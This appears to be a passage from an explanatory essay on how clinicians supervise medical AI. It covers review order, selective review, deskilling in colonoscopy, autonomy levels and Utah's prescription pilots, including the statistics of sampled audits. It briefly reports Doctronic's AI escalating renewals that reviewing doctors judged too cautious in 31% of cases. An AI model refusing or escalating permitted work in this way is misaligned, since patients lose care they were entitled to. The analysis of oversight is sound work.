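But deferring more to the AI does not always make decisions worse. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps than those who saw it second, although their overall scores did not clearly differ. Liu's review found that clinicians did better when they considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when one handed over to the other. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) found that AI input improved accuracy whether it came during or after the doctor's reasoning,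 and that input during the reasoning did as well or better.

The formula suggests why. Seeing the AI's answer first probably lowers both *c* and *f*, and when the AI is right about nine times in ten, the fall in *f* matters more. Having doctors judge first makes more sense if the AI is weaker, or if its rare errors are much more harmful than the errors doctors introduce.

A doctor's opinion can also sway the AI, so the AI's second opinion may partly repeat the doctor's own. When Everett's team compared samples of cases, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses in 48% of cases if it had seen them, but in only 3% if it had answered before the doctor.

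In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) tested how clinicians' notes affect AI diagnoses, using 61 published cases and 21 configurations of eight models. Expert notes containing the correct diagnosis made the models 20.4 percentage points more likely on average to include it in their answers. Notes that omitted it made them 5.4 points less likely to include it, and GPT-4o 29.8 points less likely. The models with the most computing time for reasoning tended to resist such notes better. A safe arrangement is therefore to have the AI record its answer before it receives the doctor's, even if the doctor sees the AI's answer early.

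### Reviewing only some cases

A hospital can also send the reviewer only the cases where the AI is most likely to be wrong. Nina Kottler, a radiologist and the chief medical AI officer of Mosaic Clinical Technologies, gave Knowable Magazine the example of a tool that is wrong on 30% of scans in which the patient moved.

Suppose the patient moved during 100 of 1,000 scans. The AI is wrong on 30 of those and on 20 of the other 900, so it is 95% accurate overall. The doctor from the first table corrects half of its errors and changes 5% of its right answers to wrong ones. If she reviews every scan, accuracy falls to 92.75%. If she reviews only the 100 scans with movement, she corrects 15 errors and introduces 3.5, so accuracy rises to 96.15%.

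This works because movement is a visible warning sign, but it would not help with the 20 errors on clear scans, because nobody would review those scans. Rajpurkar proposes a similar division in which the AI reads the cases it is confident about and clinicians read the rest, seeing the AI's advice only when they are unsure. His team found that AI helped most when it was confident and the clinician was not, and that uncertain AI advice made clinicians perform worse. This division fails when the AI is confident but wrong, and Wu and colleagues warn that language models cannot reliably indicate how uncertain they are.

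Other AI models can warn a reviewer that an AI's advice may be wrong. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors trained in using AI received advice from ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases. The advice on three of the cases contained deliberate errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light rating for each case, produced by three models from different families. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the others. The trial cannot show which of the two aids helped, or how well the ratings would work on errors that were not inserted deliberately.

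An AI can also do the whole review, and the same formula applies to it as to a human reviewer. Wu and colleagues had some models revise other models' advice, and found that a model improved another's advice by 2.6 points more on average than it improved its own. The order mattered, because a weak model reviewing last could make the advice worse.

People and AI can also divide a task instead of reviewing each other's work. In the 2026 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, teams did better when each partner handled a different part. Dividing the work may not have caused the improvement, however, and only three of the 106 earlier experiments had assigned separate parts in advance.

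### Test cases and real patients

Most of this evidence comes from vignettes, short written cases that already include the facts. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies, found that researchers usually measured short-term performance on a task and seldom measured what happened to patients. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the evidence on doctors working with language models as preliminary and highly uncertain.

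Vignettes could make reviewers look worse than they are. They give the doctor and the AI the same facts, so the doctor cannot draw on what she would have learned from meeting the patient. Checklist scores may also favour an AI that writes down everything over a doctor who leaves out steps she considers obvious.

Other features make reviewers look better. Doctors in a trial know someone is grading them, nobody interrupts them, and they are not at the end of a night shift. In the trials by Goh's and Everett's teams, they spent around ten minutes on each case. Doctors also have more chance to become suspicious when researchers plant errors in half of the cases than when a system errs in one case in a hundred. Because some features make reviewers look worse and others make them look better, a hospital cannot get its own values of *c* and *f* from vignettes.

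*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) uses records from a hospital system to study how radiologists worked with an AI that looked for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. At first, radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's positive findings, but by the second year they rejected 12%. Some radiologists rejected half of these findings and others accepted nearly all. The number of scans each radiologist read per month nearly doubled, and patient mortality did not change.

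The fall in rejections could mean that radiologists had learned to trust correct findings, which would lower *f*, or that they had stopped catching false ones, which would lower *c*. Follow-up scans do not show which explanation is right. After radiologists had diagnosed a clot that the AI had not detected, both the radiologist and the AI found no clot in 54% of the scans taken in the next 30 days. The first diagnosis may have been wrong, or treatment may have dissolved the clot.

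Kottler would track how often each radiologist agrees with the AI. If the AI is 95% accurate and a radiologist accepts 99 of every 100 findings, someone should talk to that radiologist. This check is easy and would identify radiologists who agree far too often or too rarely, but a radiologist who accepts 95 might have rejected five correct findings and accepted all five wrong ones. To detect this, the hospital would have to establish the correct diagnosis for a sample of both accepted and rejected findings.

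## Whether people keep the skills that supervision needs

Working with AI for years may change how well a person can review it. If an AI is right 90% of the time, a doctor who corrects half of its errors and spoils 5% of its right answers raises accuracy to 90.5%. If she gets out of practice and corrects only a quarter of the errors, but still spoils 5% of the right answers, accuracy falls to 88%, which is worse than the AI without her review.

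### Bainbridge's ironies

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in automated industrial plants in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), long before AI could read medical scans. In her account, designers think human operators are unreliable, so they automate as much of the work as possible and leave operators the tasks they can't work out how to automate. Operators also have to monitor the automatic system and take over when it fails.

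Taking over requires practice. An experienced operator can move a process to a new setting smoothly with a few adjustments, while a beginner overcorrects and sends it swinging around the target. Physical skills fade without use, so an expert who has only watched for a long time may perform like a beginner when she takes over. By then something has already gone wrong, so she needs more skill than usual.

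An operator's understanding of the plant fades too. People remember best what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. To take over, she also needs to know what the plant is currently doing. Operators who ran plants by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing, but someone who takes over in an emergency doesn't have that time.

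Watching is no easier, because after about half an hour even a highly motivated person can't keep her attention on a display where little happens. Designers can add alarms, but then someone has to notice when the alarms fail. Bainbridge called it "an impossible task" to monitor a computer that the company installed because it makes better decisions than the operator, since the operator has little basis for judging those decisions.

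She drew two conclusions that also apply to AI. The first people to supervise an automated system learned the work by doing it by hand, but their successors won't have that experience. The most reliable systems may also need the most spending on training, because their operators rarely have to step in.

Bainbridge relied on reasoning and other people's experiments, and did not measure how much skill operators had lost. Her argument is strongest for a human on call, who gets only the cases the machine can't handle. It applies less to a radiologist who reads each scan before looking at the AI's marks, because that radiologist still practises all day.

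### Nineteen doctors in Poland

The best-known medical evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera on a flexible tube and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that began using AI to mark suspected growths at the end of 2021. The centres used the AI on some days but not others. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 27.6 years' experience.

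The researchers compared the three months before the AI arrived with the three months after. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre, when doctors were still getting used to the AI. They measured the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma or cancer. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

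| Colonoscopies | Adenoma or cancer found | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 226 of 795 | 28.4% |
| After it arrived, AI off | 145 of 648 | 22.4% |
| After it arrived, AI on | 186 of 734 | 25.3% |

The detection rate without AI fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusted for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding a growth were 31% lower. But doctors found as many advanced adenomas per colonoscopy as before, and eight cancers compared with six before, so any growths they missed were probably less dangerous.

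The result also raised doubts about earlier trials of the technology. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, cites an analysis of 44 randomised trials in which the detection rate was 44.7% with AI and 36.7% without. Yuichi Mori, the Polish study's senior author, suggests in The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists* that earlier use of AI had made doctors in such trials worse at working without it, which would exaggerate the benefit of AI. Zhou replies that this is hard to support without checking whether the doctors in each trial had used AI before.

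### Other explanations for the fall

The study compared two periods, so anything else that changed between them could have caused the fall. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, told Science Media Centre Spain (2025) that workload might be responsible, because colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. But these figures probably overstate the extra work. Poland suspended its bowel-screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity for diagnostic patients from the waiting list. The study counted only diagnostic colonoscopies, so the doctors may largely have been seeing diagnostic patients in place of screening patients.

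That swap makes the mix of patients a more serious problem. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, and more of them were men, which would raise it. The researchers adjusted for both, but they did not know why 35% of the earlier patients and 40% of the later ones had come for a colonoscopy. They also had no record of how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel while withdrawing the camera, and doctors who hurry find fewer growths even if their skills haven't declined.

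If AI had added about eight points, as it did in the trials, and nothing else had changed, the rate on days with AI would have been around 36%. It was 25.3%, lower than before the centres had AI. Loss of skill could explain this if it also made doctors search less well with AI, but so could hurried examinations or patients with fewer growths to find.

Lack of practice is an unlikely cause. The doctors performed 648 colonoscopies without AI in the later period, not far below the 795 in the earlier one, and skills built over decades probably wouldn't fade in three months. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that doctors who rely on AI become less motivated and focused when it is off.

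### Later colonoscopy studies

A longer Japanese study found no decline. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, spent three years following a centre that had AI in half of its examination rooms. Across 53 doctors, they compared 2,356 colonoscopies with AI to 2,356 similar ones without it. Doctors who had been good at finding adenomas kept improving even when they worked without AI. The others neither improved nor got worse.

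An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this reassuring but points out that the study covered a single centre and that its team included developers of the AI. A letter about the same data, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), notes that doctors without AI found more large adenomas and more than twice as many invasive cancers. It suggests that AI may distract doctors with tiny growths, which would be a problem with how they work with AI and could happen without any loss of skill. A gap that large could also mean that the patients differed, since invasive cancers are usually harder to overlook than tiny growths.

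A third study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed doctors before, during and after their use of AI. Seven inexperienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 31.9% of colonoscopies before they had AI, 39.5% with it and 36.3% after losing it. After adjustment, the rates before and after AI did not clearly differ. The AI helped these doctors while they used it, but they neither learned much from it nor got worse.

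The Japanese study is larger and longer than the Polish one, but neither randomly assigned doctors to work with or without AI. Together, the results make a rapid, general loss of skill unlikely, but they do not rule out a slower loss or a loss among doctors who always use AI.

### Forgetting, never learning and trying less

A person may do badly without AI because she has lost a skill, because she never had it, or because she isn't trying as hard. Medical educators call losing a skill "deskilling" and never gaining it "never-skilling". *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* also describes "mis-skilling", in which someone learns to make the same mistakes as the AI.

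The clearest example of forgetting comes from accountants who had spent more than a decade using an automated system that had no AI. Tapani Rinta-Kahila, who published a study of them in 2018, told Scientific American (*Is AI ruining our skills?*) that when the accountants lost the system, they no longer knew how to do several routine tasks. There is little comparable evidence about AI, partly because few professionals have relied on it for that long.

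Never-skilling has better evidence. In a trial published in January 2026, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin of the AI company Anthropic asked 52 software engineers to complete a task with a programming library that was new to them. Most were junior, according to The Next Web's *Never-skilling*. Half of the engineers had an AI assistant. In a quiz minutes later, those with the assistant averaged 50%, compared with 67% for the others, and did particularly badly on finding errors in code. Anyone supervising an AI that writes code needs to find errors, though a quiz straight after one task can't show what engineers learn over a career.

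Beginners may also be too inexperienced to benefit from AI's explanations. In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) gave 111 medical students correct, misleading or no explanations from AI. Misleading explanations made the students' diagnoses less accurate, and correct ones did not clearly help.

But training with AI can also build skills. He, Li and colleagues (2025) ran a field experiment in which 336 medical students learned to diagnose lung cancer. Training with AI improved their accuracy, as did having AI during the diagnosis, and students who had both did best. In *Artificial intelligence-based expert trajectory guidance*, trainees practised stitching a kidney wound with a surgical robot while AI showed them the path an expert's instrument would take. They still did better than other trainees in three sessions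 without the guidance. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) also found that doctors who had trained with AI later performed better colonoscopies, but the study covered only six doctors and relied on past records.

These results are compatible with the Anthropic trial, because a trainee surgeon who follows a line on a screen still has to make every stitch, while an engineer can skip the thinking by asking an assistant for finished code.

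### An experiment on effort

The best evidence on effort comes from Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*. In their first experiment, people worked on 12 fraction problems, and only some of the people had GPT-5 available. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone three more problems. People who had used AI solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, while the others solved 74% and skipped 11%.

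Part of that gap may be an artefact. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but weak participants with AI could pass by copying its answers. The second experiment used a test before the AI was available to exclude people instead, and the gap in correct answers shrank to 71% against 77%. The difference in skipping was small enough to be due to chance. The results depended on how people said they had used the AI:

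| Group in the second experiment | Solved afterwards | Skipped afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| No AI available | 77% | 7% |
| Used AI mainly for answers | 65% | 13% |
| Used AI for hints or explanations | 76% | 5% |
| Had AI but did not use it | 89% | 7% |

People chose how to use the AI, so those who wanted quick answers may already have been less willing to persist. The groups had done about equally well on the earlier test, which makes this less likely but does not rule it out.

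Fifteen minutes is too short a time to forget fractions. People who copied answers had less practice on the harder problems, which may explain some of their wrong answers, but skipping a problem when a wrong answer carried no penalty looks more like a loss of effort. Participants were paid the same regardless of how well they did, so a doctor with a patient in front of her would presumably try harder. If the fall in Poland was real, though, reduced effort would explain its speed better than forgetting would.

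### How fast manual skill fades

Airline pilots are the usual comparison because autopilots have done much of their flying for decades. In a reply to critics, Budzyń and two co-authors cite a 2016 study by Haslbeck and Hoermann as evidence that heavy automation has weakened pilots' manual skills. This supports Bainbridge's claim that skills fade, but does not establish how long a pilot can safely go without practice, and Bainbridge gave no rate of decline for plant operators.

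Robert Wachter points out in AAMC's *Could using AI erode a doctor’s ability to think?* that pilots have to pass simulator tests every six months. A hospital could copy that interval, but it may not suit radiologists. Bainbridge's distinction between kinds of skill is more useful. She thought that fine physical control, such as timing and how far to turn a dial, was especially likely to fade. Colonoscopy requires fine control of an instrument and a trained eye, so one testing interval may not suit both skills.

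### Skills that may safely lapse

Wachter says he can no longer read a map and doesn't mind. The surgeon Nabil Chehade makes a similar argument in Tanner (2026), *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* When keyhole and robotic surgery spread, he worried that younger surgeons would not know how to open the abdomen if something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, he says, the technology has improved so much that surgeons can treat many of these complications without opening the patient up.

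Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter about the Polish study, call this kind of change "skill reallocation". A doctor who no longer has to search every frame for growths could concentrate on exposing the whole bowel lining and deciding which growths matter. But in an experiment cited by another letter in the same exchange, AI did not free doctors to search more thoroughly. Their eyes travelled less across the image when they used AI, and they more often mistook normal tissue for polyps.

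A calculation supports letting some skills lapse. Suppose AI adds eight points to the detection rate when it is on, and relying on it lowers the rate by six points when it is off. The average rate then rises as long as the AI is available for more than 6 ÷ (8 + 6), or about 43%, of colonoscopies. A system that rarely fails would be available far more often than that.

The average doesn't show what happens in an outage, when every patient loses the AI at once and some can't wait for it to return. Emanuel wants hospitals to be ready for such outages. Eric Poon of Duke Health says that "when the AI is not there, everybody is uncomfortable". A hospital could postpone routine colonoscopies, as a plant can shut down a process that is safe to stop, but it can't postpone care for a suspected brain bleed.

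Unusual cases are harder to plan for. Chehade says the new technology can handle many complications, but not all, so some patients still need a surgeon who can open the abdomen. When keyhole surgery spread, many older surgeons could still do this. A hospital that lets a skill lapse before technology can replace it won't have such people to fall back on.

Chehade's comparison fails when people need the skill to judge the AI. A surgeon who has forgotten how to do open surgery can still see whether a keyhole operation is going well. But a radiologist who can no longer read scans without AI can't judge whether the AI has read them correctly, so the ACP's warning about deskilling applies to her. If the hospital relies on her to check the AI, it can't let her skill lapse, even if the AI rarely breaks down. If the AI works alone and auditors check its results against later diagnoses, the hospital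 needs fewer people with the skill, but it still needs some to establish the correct diagnoses.

### Practice without AI

The most direct remedy is to keep practising. Bainbridge suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short time in each shift. Van de Sande and colleagues likewise propose regular periods of work or simulation with the AI off. No trial has shown how much practice is enough. In the colonoscopy studies, doctors in both Poland and Japan often worked without AI, yet detection fell in one study and held steady in the other. Mori told Scientific American in June 2026 that there was "no established solution against deskilling".

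Simulators let people practise without risk to patients or machinery. Bainbridge thought a primitive one could teach the basic behaviour of a plant, but that people needed a realistic one to learn fast reactions. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has foreseen, so she wanted operators to learn general problem-solving strategies as well as responses to known emergencies. Practice is easier to arrange for radiologists, because a hospital can give them old scans with known diagnoses. The hospital could include scans that the AI got wrong, to test whether radiologists can still catch its errors. Bainbridge warned against making the real system fail more often to keep people alert, because they would stop trusting it.

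### Thinking before asking the AI

Another remedy is for doctors to reach their own opinion before they see the AI's. BMJ's *Don’t let AI steal your first thought* (2026) recommends this especially for junior doctors, who may not yet have the experience to spot the AI's mistakes. The psychiatrist Arthur Lazarus gives the same advice to everyone.

Having doctors judge a case before they see the AI's analysis may conflict with what is best for today's patient. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors who saw the analysis first did better on the final diagnosis and next steps. The trial did not test whether either order preserves skill over the years. A hospital might accept slightly worse results on some cases to keep its doctors competent, but it would need to know how much skill this preserved. It could limit the harm to patients by having doctors judge first only on a sample of cases,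 or on old ones.

Hints are a possible compromise. In Liu's second experiment, people who asked for hints did about as well afterwards as those who never had AI. Wachter would like AI tools that sometimes test or coach doctors as well as giving them answers.

Some medical schools have considered banning AI for trainees in their first years, Adam Rodman says in The New York Times' *Are AI tools making doctors worse at their jobs?* (2025). A ban would keep trainees practicing on their own, but it would remove the kind of AI teaching that helped students diagnose lung cancer. A better rule might allow AI that guides or corrects a trainee's own attempt and restrict AI that supplies the answer. Trainees would still need tests without AI, because it can hide a lack of skill until they lose access to it, as an editorial quoted in the limbic's *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*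 warns.

The same applies to experienced doctors. Fan (2026) argues in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* that records of AI use show what people produce with it but not whether they are becoming more capable without it. Van de Sande and colleagues therefore want hospitals to measure doctors' performance with and without AI separately. Switching the AI off on randomly chosen days, as the Polish centres did, would give hospitals this measurement and doctors some practice. But if the AI helps, patients who come on those days get worse care, so a hospital should do this no more often than necessary.

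## How clinical AI is supervised in practice

Hospitals and online clinics differ mainly in how much they let their AI do before a clinician has to agree. Some have a doctor look at every case the AI handles. Others check only some of the AI's decisions, after it has cleared a scan or issued a prescription by itself.

### A scale of clinical autonomy

Liu and Liu's *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, published in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* (JMIR) in November 2026, presents a five-level scale for comparing these arrangements.

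| Level | Name | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | Informational support | Supplies information |
| A1 | Advisory decision support | Recommends a decision |
| A2 | Human-confirmed execution | Prepares an action that a person must authorise |
| A3 | Bounded delegated action | Acts within set limits without approval for each case |
| A4 | Adaptive autonomous management | Manages care and adapts what it does |

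The action-enablement boundary separates A1 systems, which give advice, from A2 systems, which prepare orders that need only a clinician's authorisation. With an A1 system, such as the AI Consult tool in Kenya, the clinician has to write any order herself. Liu and Liu require the authorisation of an A2 order to be explicit, informed and specific to the case, because approving a finished order takes much less thought than writing one.

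The delegation boundary lies between A2 and A3. From A3 upward, the AI acts on a case without anyone authorising the action at the time. A doctor may still review the decision a week later, but the patient may have taken the drug by then.

The scale applies to a particular task and action, so one product can be at several levels. Liu and Liu also want a written "automation scope of practice" that records what the AI may do and under what conditions. They think A1 or A2 may remain the right level for some work, and they don't treat A4 as a goal. The scale is still a proposal, and they call for independent tests of whether different people classify the same system the same way.

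### Breast screening in Sweden

Swedish screening programmes normally have two radiologists read each mammogram. The MASAI trial tested whether AI could identify which ones needed two readers. Software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score and the software's marks on suspicious areas, and they decided which women to call back.

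The AI's marks are advice, so they count as A1. Its sorting of scans is closer to A3, because nobody approves each decision to skip a second reading. But a radiologist still reads every scan, so a woman whose scan is scored too low loses only the second reading.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026, *The Lancet*) reports the full results of a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or the usual reading by two radiologists. Screening detected 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it. Specificity, the share of women without cancer who correctly got a negative result, was 98.5% in both groups. Radiologists did about 44% fewer readings in the AI group.

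The meaning of the detection figures depends on interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a negative screening and before the next one is due. Screening found 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the other group, and doctors later diagnosed 82 and 93 interval cancers, respectively. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. Most of the extra cancers would probably not have caused symptoms before the next screening. Finding them early may have helped some women, but others may have had treatment for a cancer that would never have harmed them.

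HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 with double reading. That is 12% fewer, but given the number of cases, the true effect could be anything from about 35% fewer to 18% more. The result is good evidence that the programme could save radiologists' time without missing many more dangerous cancers, but weaker evidence that AI reduces interval cancers.

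epocrates describes the method as "AI-enabled single reading", but the scans with the highest scores still had two readers. The trial did not test AI reading scans alone, so it cannot show whether the remaining radiologist is necessary.

### A plan that waits for a doctor

*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's test of an A2 arrangement with a version of AMIE, its conversational system. The AI interviews the patient by text but may not give a diagnosis or personal medical advice. It then writes a summary, a list of possible diagnoses, a treatment plan and a draft message to the patient. A primary care doctor reads these later and can edit the plan, ask for more information or send the message. The patient gets no medical advice until the doctor sends the message.

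In 60 scenarios with actors as patients, an AI and human clinicians had to interview patients without sharing their medical opinions. The AI took better histories and wrote better plans than the nurse practitioners, physician assistants and doctors. This restriction gave the AI an advantage, because clinicians rarely have to work that way.

A doctor who reviews an AI's conversations with patients later can choose when to look at each case, and she can oversee several conversations that took place at the same time. However, she did not hear the patient, and if the AI never asked about chest pain, its summary may give her no reason to ask either. In *After FDA's pivot on clinical AI, we need AI safety research*, Goodman and Morgan (2026) point out that handing a patient over is already one of the riskiest moments in health care. They want researchers to study how much an AI should pass on and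 whether it should list every plausible diagnosis or only the most likely ones.

### Nolla's acne prescriptions

Utah lets companies move from A2 to A3 in stages. American law does not normally let AI handle prescriptions, but Utah waived its own requirements for several pilots, and the federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press article *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

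On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which AI issues first prescriptions for mild to moderate acne. An adult patient verifies her identity, fills in a questionnaire and scans her face from five angles. Within about 15 minutes she gets a treatment plan and, if appropriate, a prescription. The AI can prescribe only treatments that go on the skin, and a clinician handles anything else. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) quotes the company's plan for supervising it:

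| Stage | Patients | What physicians see | When they see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Every prescription, reviewed by two physicians independently | Before the patient gets it |
| 2 | Up to 500 | Every case | Afterwards, at least weekly |
| 3 | The rest | A 10% sample, plus every escalation and side effect | Sample drawn monthly |

Other accounts differ slightly. Becker's Hospital Review describes the final sample as weekly, and KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that the second stage covers about 500 more patients.

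In the first stage, either physician can stop a prescription. In the second, a physician can only correct or end a treatment that the patient may have been using for a week. This is usually tolerable for acne creams, because most side effects are mild and go away when the patient stops using them. In the third stage, most prescriptions never reach a physician, although patients can message one at any time and have weekly check-ins.

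To move to the next stage, Nolla needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval. The first stage must last at least four weeks and the second at least eight.

The state supervises mostly through the company's own reports. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) makes Nolla responsible for monitoring its own service and specifies that the state does not endorse it. Zach Boyd, who directs the office, told KSL that the company's monthly reports include the number of patients and any outcomes it has observed. The office can therefore act on a problem only if Nolla notices and reports it or someone else complains.

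### What a sample can detect

If a fraction *p* of prescriptions are wrong and a physician checks *n* of them at random, the chance that she sees at least one wrong prescription is

*1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

Assuming that she recognises every error she sees, this gives:

| True error rate | 50 checked | 100 checked | 500 checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 92% | 99% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 100 | 39% | 63% | 99% |
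| 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 10% | 39% |

Nolla's first 100 patients are enough to reveal a common fault but not a rare one. Even if none of them has a serious adverse event, the true rate could be as high as about 3%. After 500 patients without one, it could be as high as about 0.6%, or 60 serious events in 10,000 patients. Nolla says it tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand, which may have exposed rarer faults, but tests on stored cases can't show how patients react to the treatment.

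The 95% target is also less strict than it looks. An AI that physicians would agree with 93% of the time in the long run would still reach 95% by chance in about 29% of tests on 100 patients. A system with 90% agreement would pass about 6% of the time, so the test is much better at screening out systems well below the target than those just short of it.

The third stage can also miss errors. If the AI treats 500 people in a month, a physician samples 50 of them, so each unnoticed error has only a one-in-ten chance of being in the sample. With so few cases, a decline in accuracy would also take time to detect. If the error rate doubled from 2% to 4%, the expected number of errors in the monthly sample would rise from one to two. The physician would see two or more errors in 60% of months, compared with 26% before the decline. Over a year, the expected total would be 24 errors instead of 12,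 which is an easier difference to detect, but by then 6,000 people would have used the service.

Reviewing every escalation and side effect helps because those cases are more likely to involve an error. But this works only when the AI or the patient notices something wrong. If the AI mistakes another skin condition for acne and the prescribed cream does little harm, the patient may conclude only that the cream doesn't work. Nolla's weekly check-ins should catch some of these patients, since those who don't improve go to a clinician.

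### Utah's refill pilots

In a pilot that began in January 2026, Doctronic's AI renews existing prescriptions, for $4 each, covering about 190 drugs. It cannot start or change treatments or renew controlled drugs. Healthesystems describes a contract under which doctors check the first 250 patients' renewals in advance and the next 1,000 afterwards, followed by a monthly review of 5% to 10%. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), the requirement to check the first 250 applies separately to each group of medicines, which may help explain why the pilot was still in its first phase in August.

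Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results for the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first doctor to review these recommendations agreed with 91% of them. When she wanted more information, a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one of the two doctors supported 97% of the AI's renewal recommendations.

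The 97% figure is biased upward because a second opinion could only raise it. No second doctor checked the renewals that the first had approved, though a second doctor might have objected to some of them. The reviewers were also Doctronic's own doctors, but the state has since started an independent review.

In the other 28% of cases, the AI passed the request to a clinician, and the reviewing doctors thought it was too cautious in 31% of these. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, says the company can tune the system to approve more. This would save patients time, but it could let through some renewals that the AI now stops. The earlier reviews would not show how safe the new setting was, so doctors would again need to check renewals in advance for a while.

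About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents. Outside testers had found weaknesses that someone could exploit deliberately, but the office thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. That April, the state's medical licensing board, which had learned of the pilot only after it went live, called for its immediate suspension. The office has since set up a joint working group with the board.

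The final samples could be very small. Doctronic received 2,317 requests from January to September, or about 257 a month, and its AI completed fewer than 600 of them. Even if the AI had completed all 2,317, a 5% to 10% sample would be 13 to 26 requests a month. If one renewal in 100 were wrong, a monthly sample would have only a 12% to 23% chance of including an error.

Legion Health runs a similar pilot for psychiatric drugs, with the same steps of 250 and 1,000 requests. Its AI renews drugs only for stable patients and must refer anyone with signs of suicidal thoughts, mania, severe side effects or pregnancy to a clinician, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Smarter Psychiatry. Faster Refills. Safer Care*. These rules make sense because a random sample is a poor way to find one suicidal patient among hundreds of stable ones, but they still depend on what the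 patient tells the AI.

In November, the Utah office published a draft law that would define "meaningful review". According to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026), a licensed clinician would have to evaluate the output for each patient before the patient received it, and have the power to change or reject it. The definition would exclude checking samples, reviewing afterwards, letting an output go ahead unless someone objects, and review by a clinician with too little time or information.

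Nolla's first stage could meet this definition, but its second and third could not. The draft would still allow such systems under temporary agreements with the state, so it mainly bars calling them doctor-supervised when no doctor has judged the case. The part about time and information is the hardest to enforce, because a signature doesn't show how long a doctor spent thinking.

### Scans that no doctor reads

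Autonomous image readers also work at A3. In 2018, the FDA authorised IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, to look for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. A worker in a primary care clinic photographs the patient's eyes. The software prompts the worker to retake poor pictures, then either refers the patient to an eye specialist or recommends another test in 12 months.

In the trial that supported the approval of IDx-DR, software that screens for diabetic retinopathy, Abràmoff and colleagues (2018) found that it detected 87.2% of patients with more than mild disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of the others. At those rates, if 200 of 1,000 patients have more than mild disease, the software misses about 26 of them and refers about 74 of the others unnecessarily. A specialist can correct the unnecessary referrals but doesn't see the missed patients. They are tested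 again a year later, but the same software may miss them again.

Oxipit's ChestLink writes reports on chest X-rays that it classifies as normal and leaves the rest to radiologists. *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare* (2025) proposes a similar division, in which AI handles some cases alone and assists clinicians with others. *Beyond autonomy* states that ChestLink detects 99.9% of abnormal scans and reports 36.4% of normal ones by itself, but the Danish study it cites, by Plesner and colleagues (2023), gives 99.1% and 28%.

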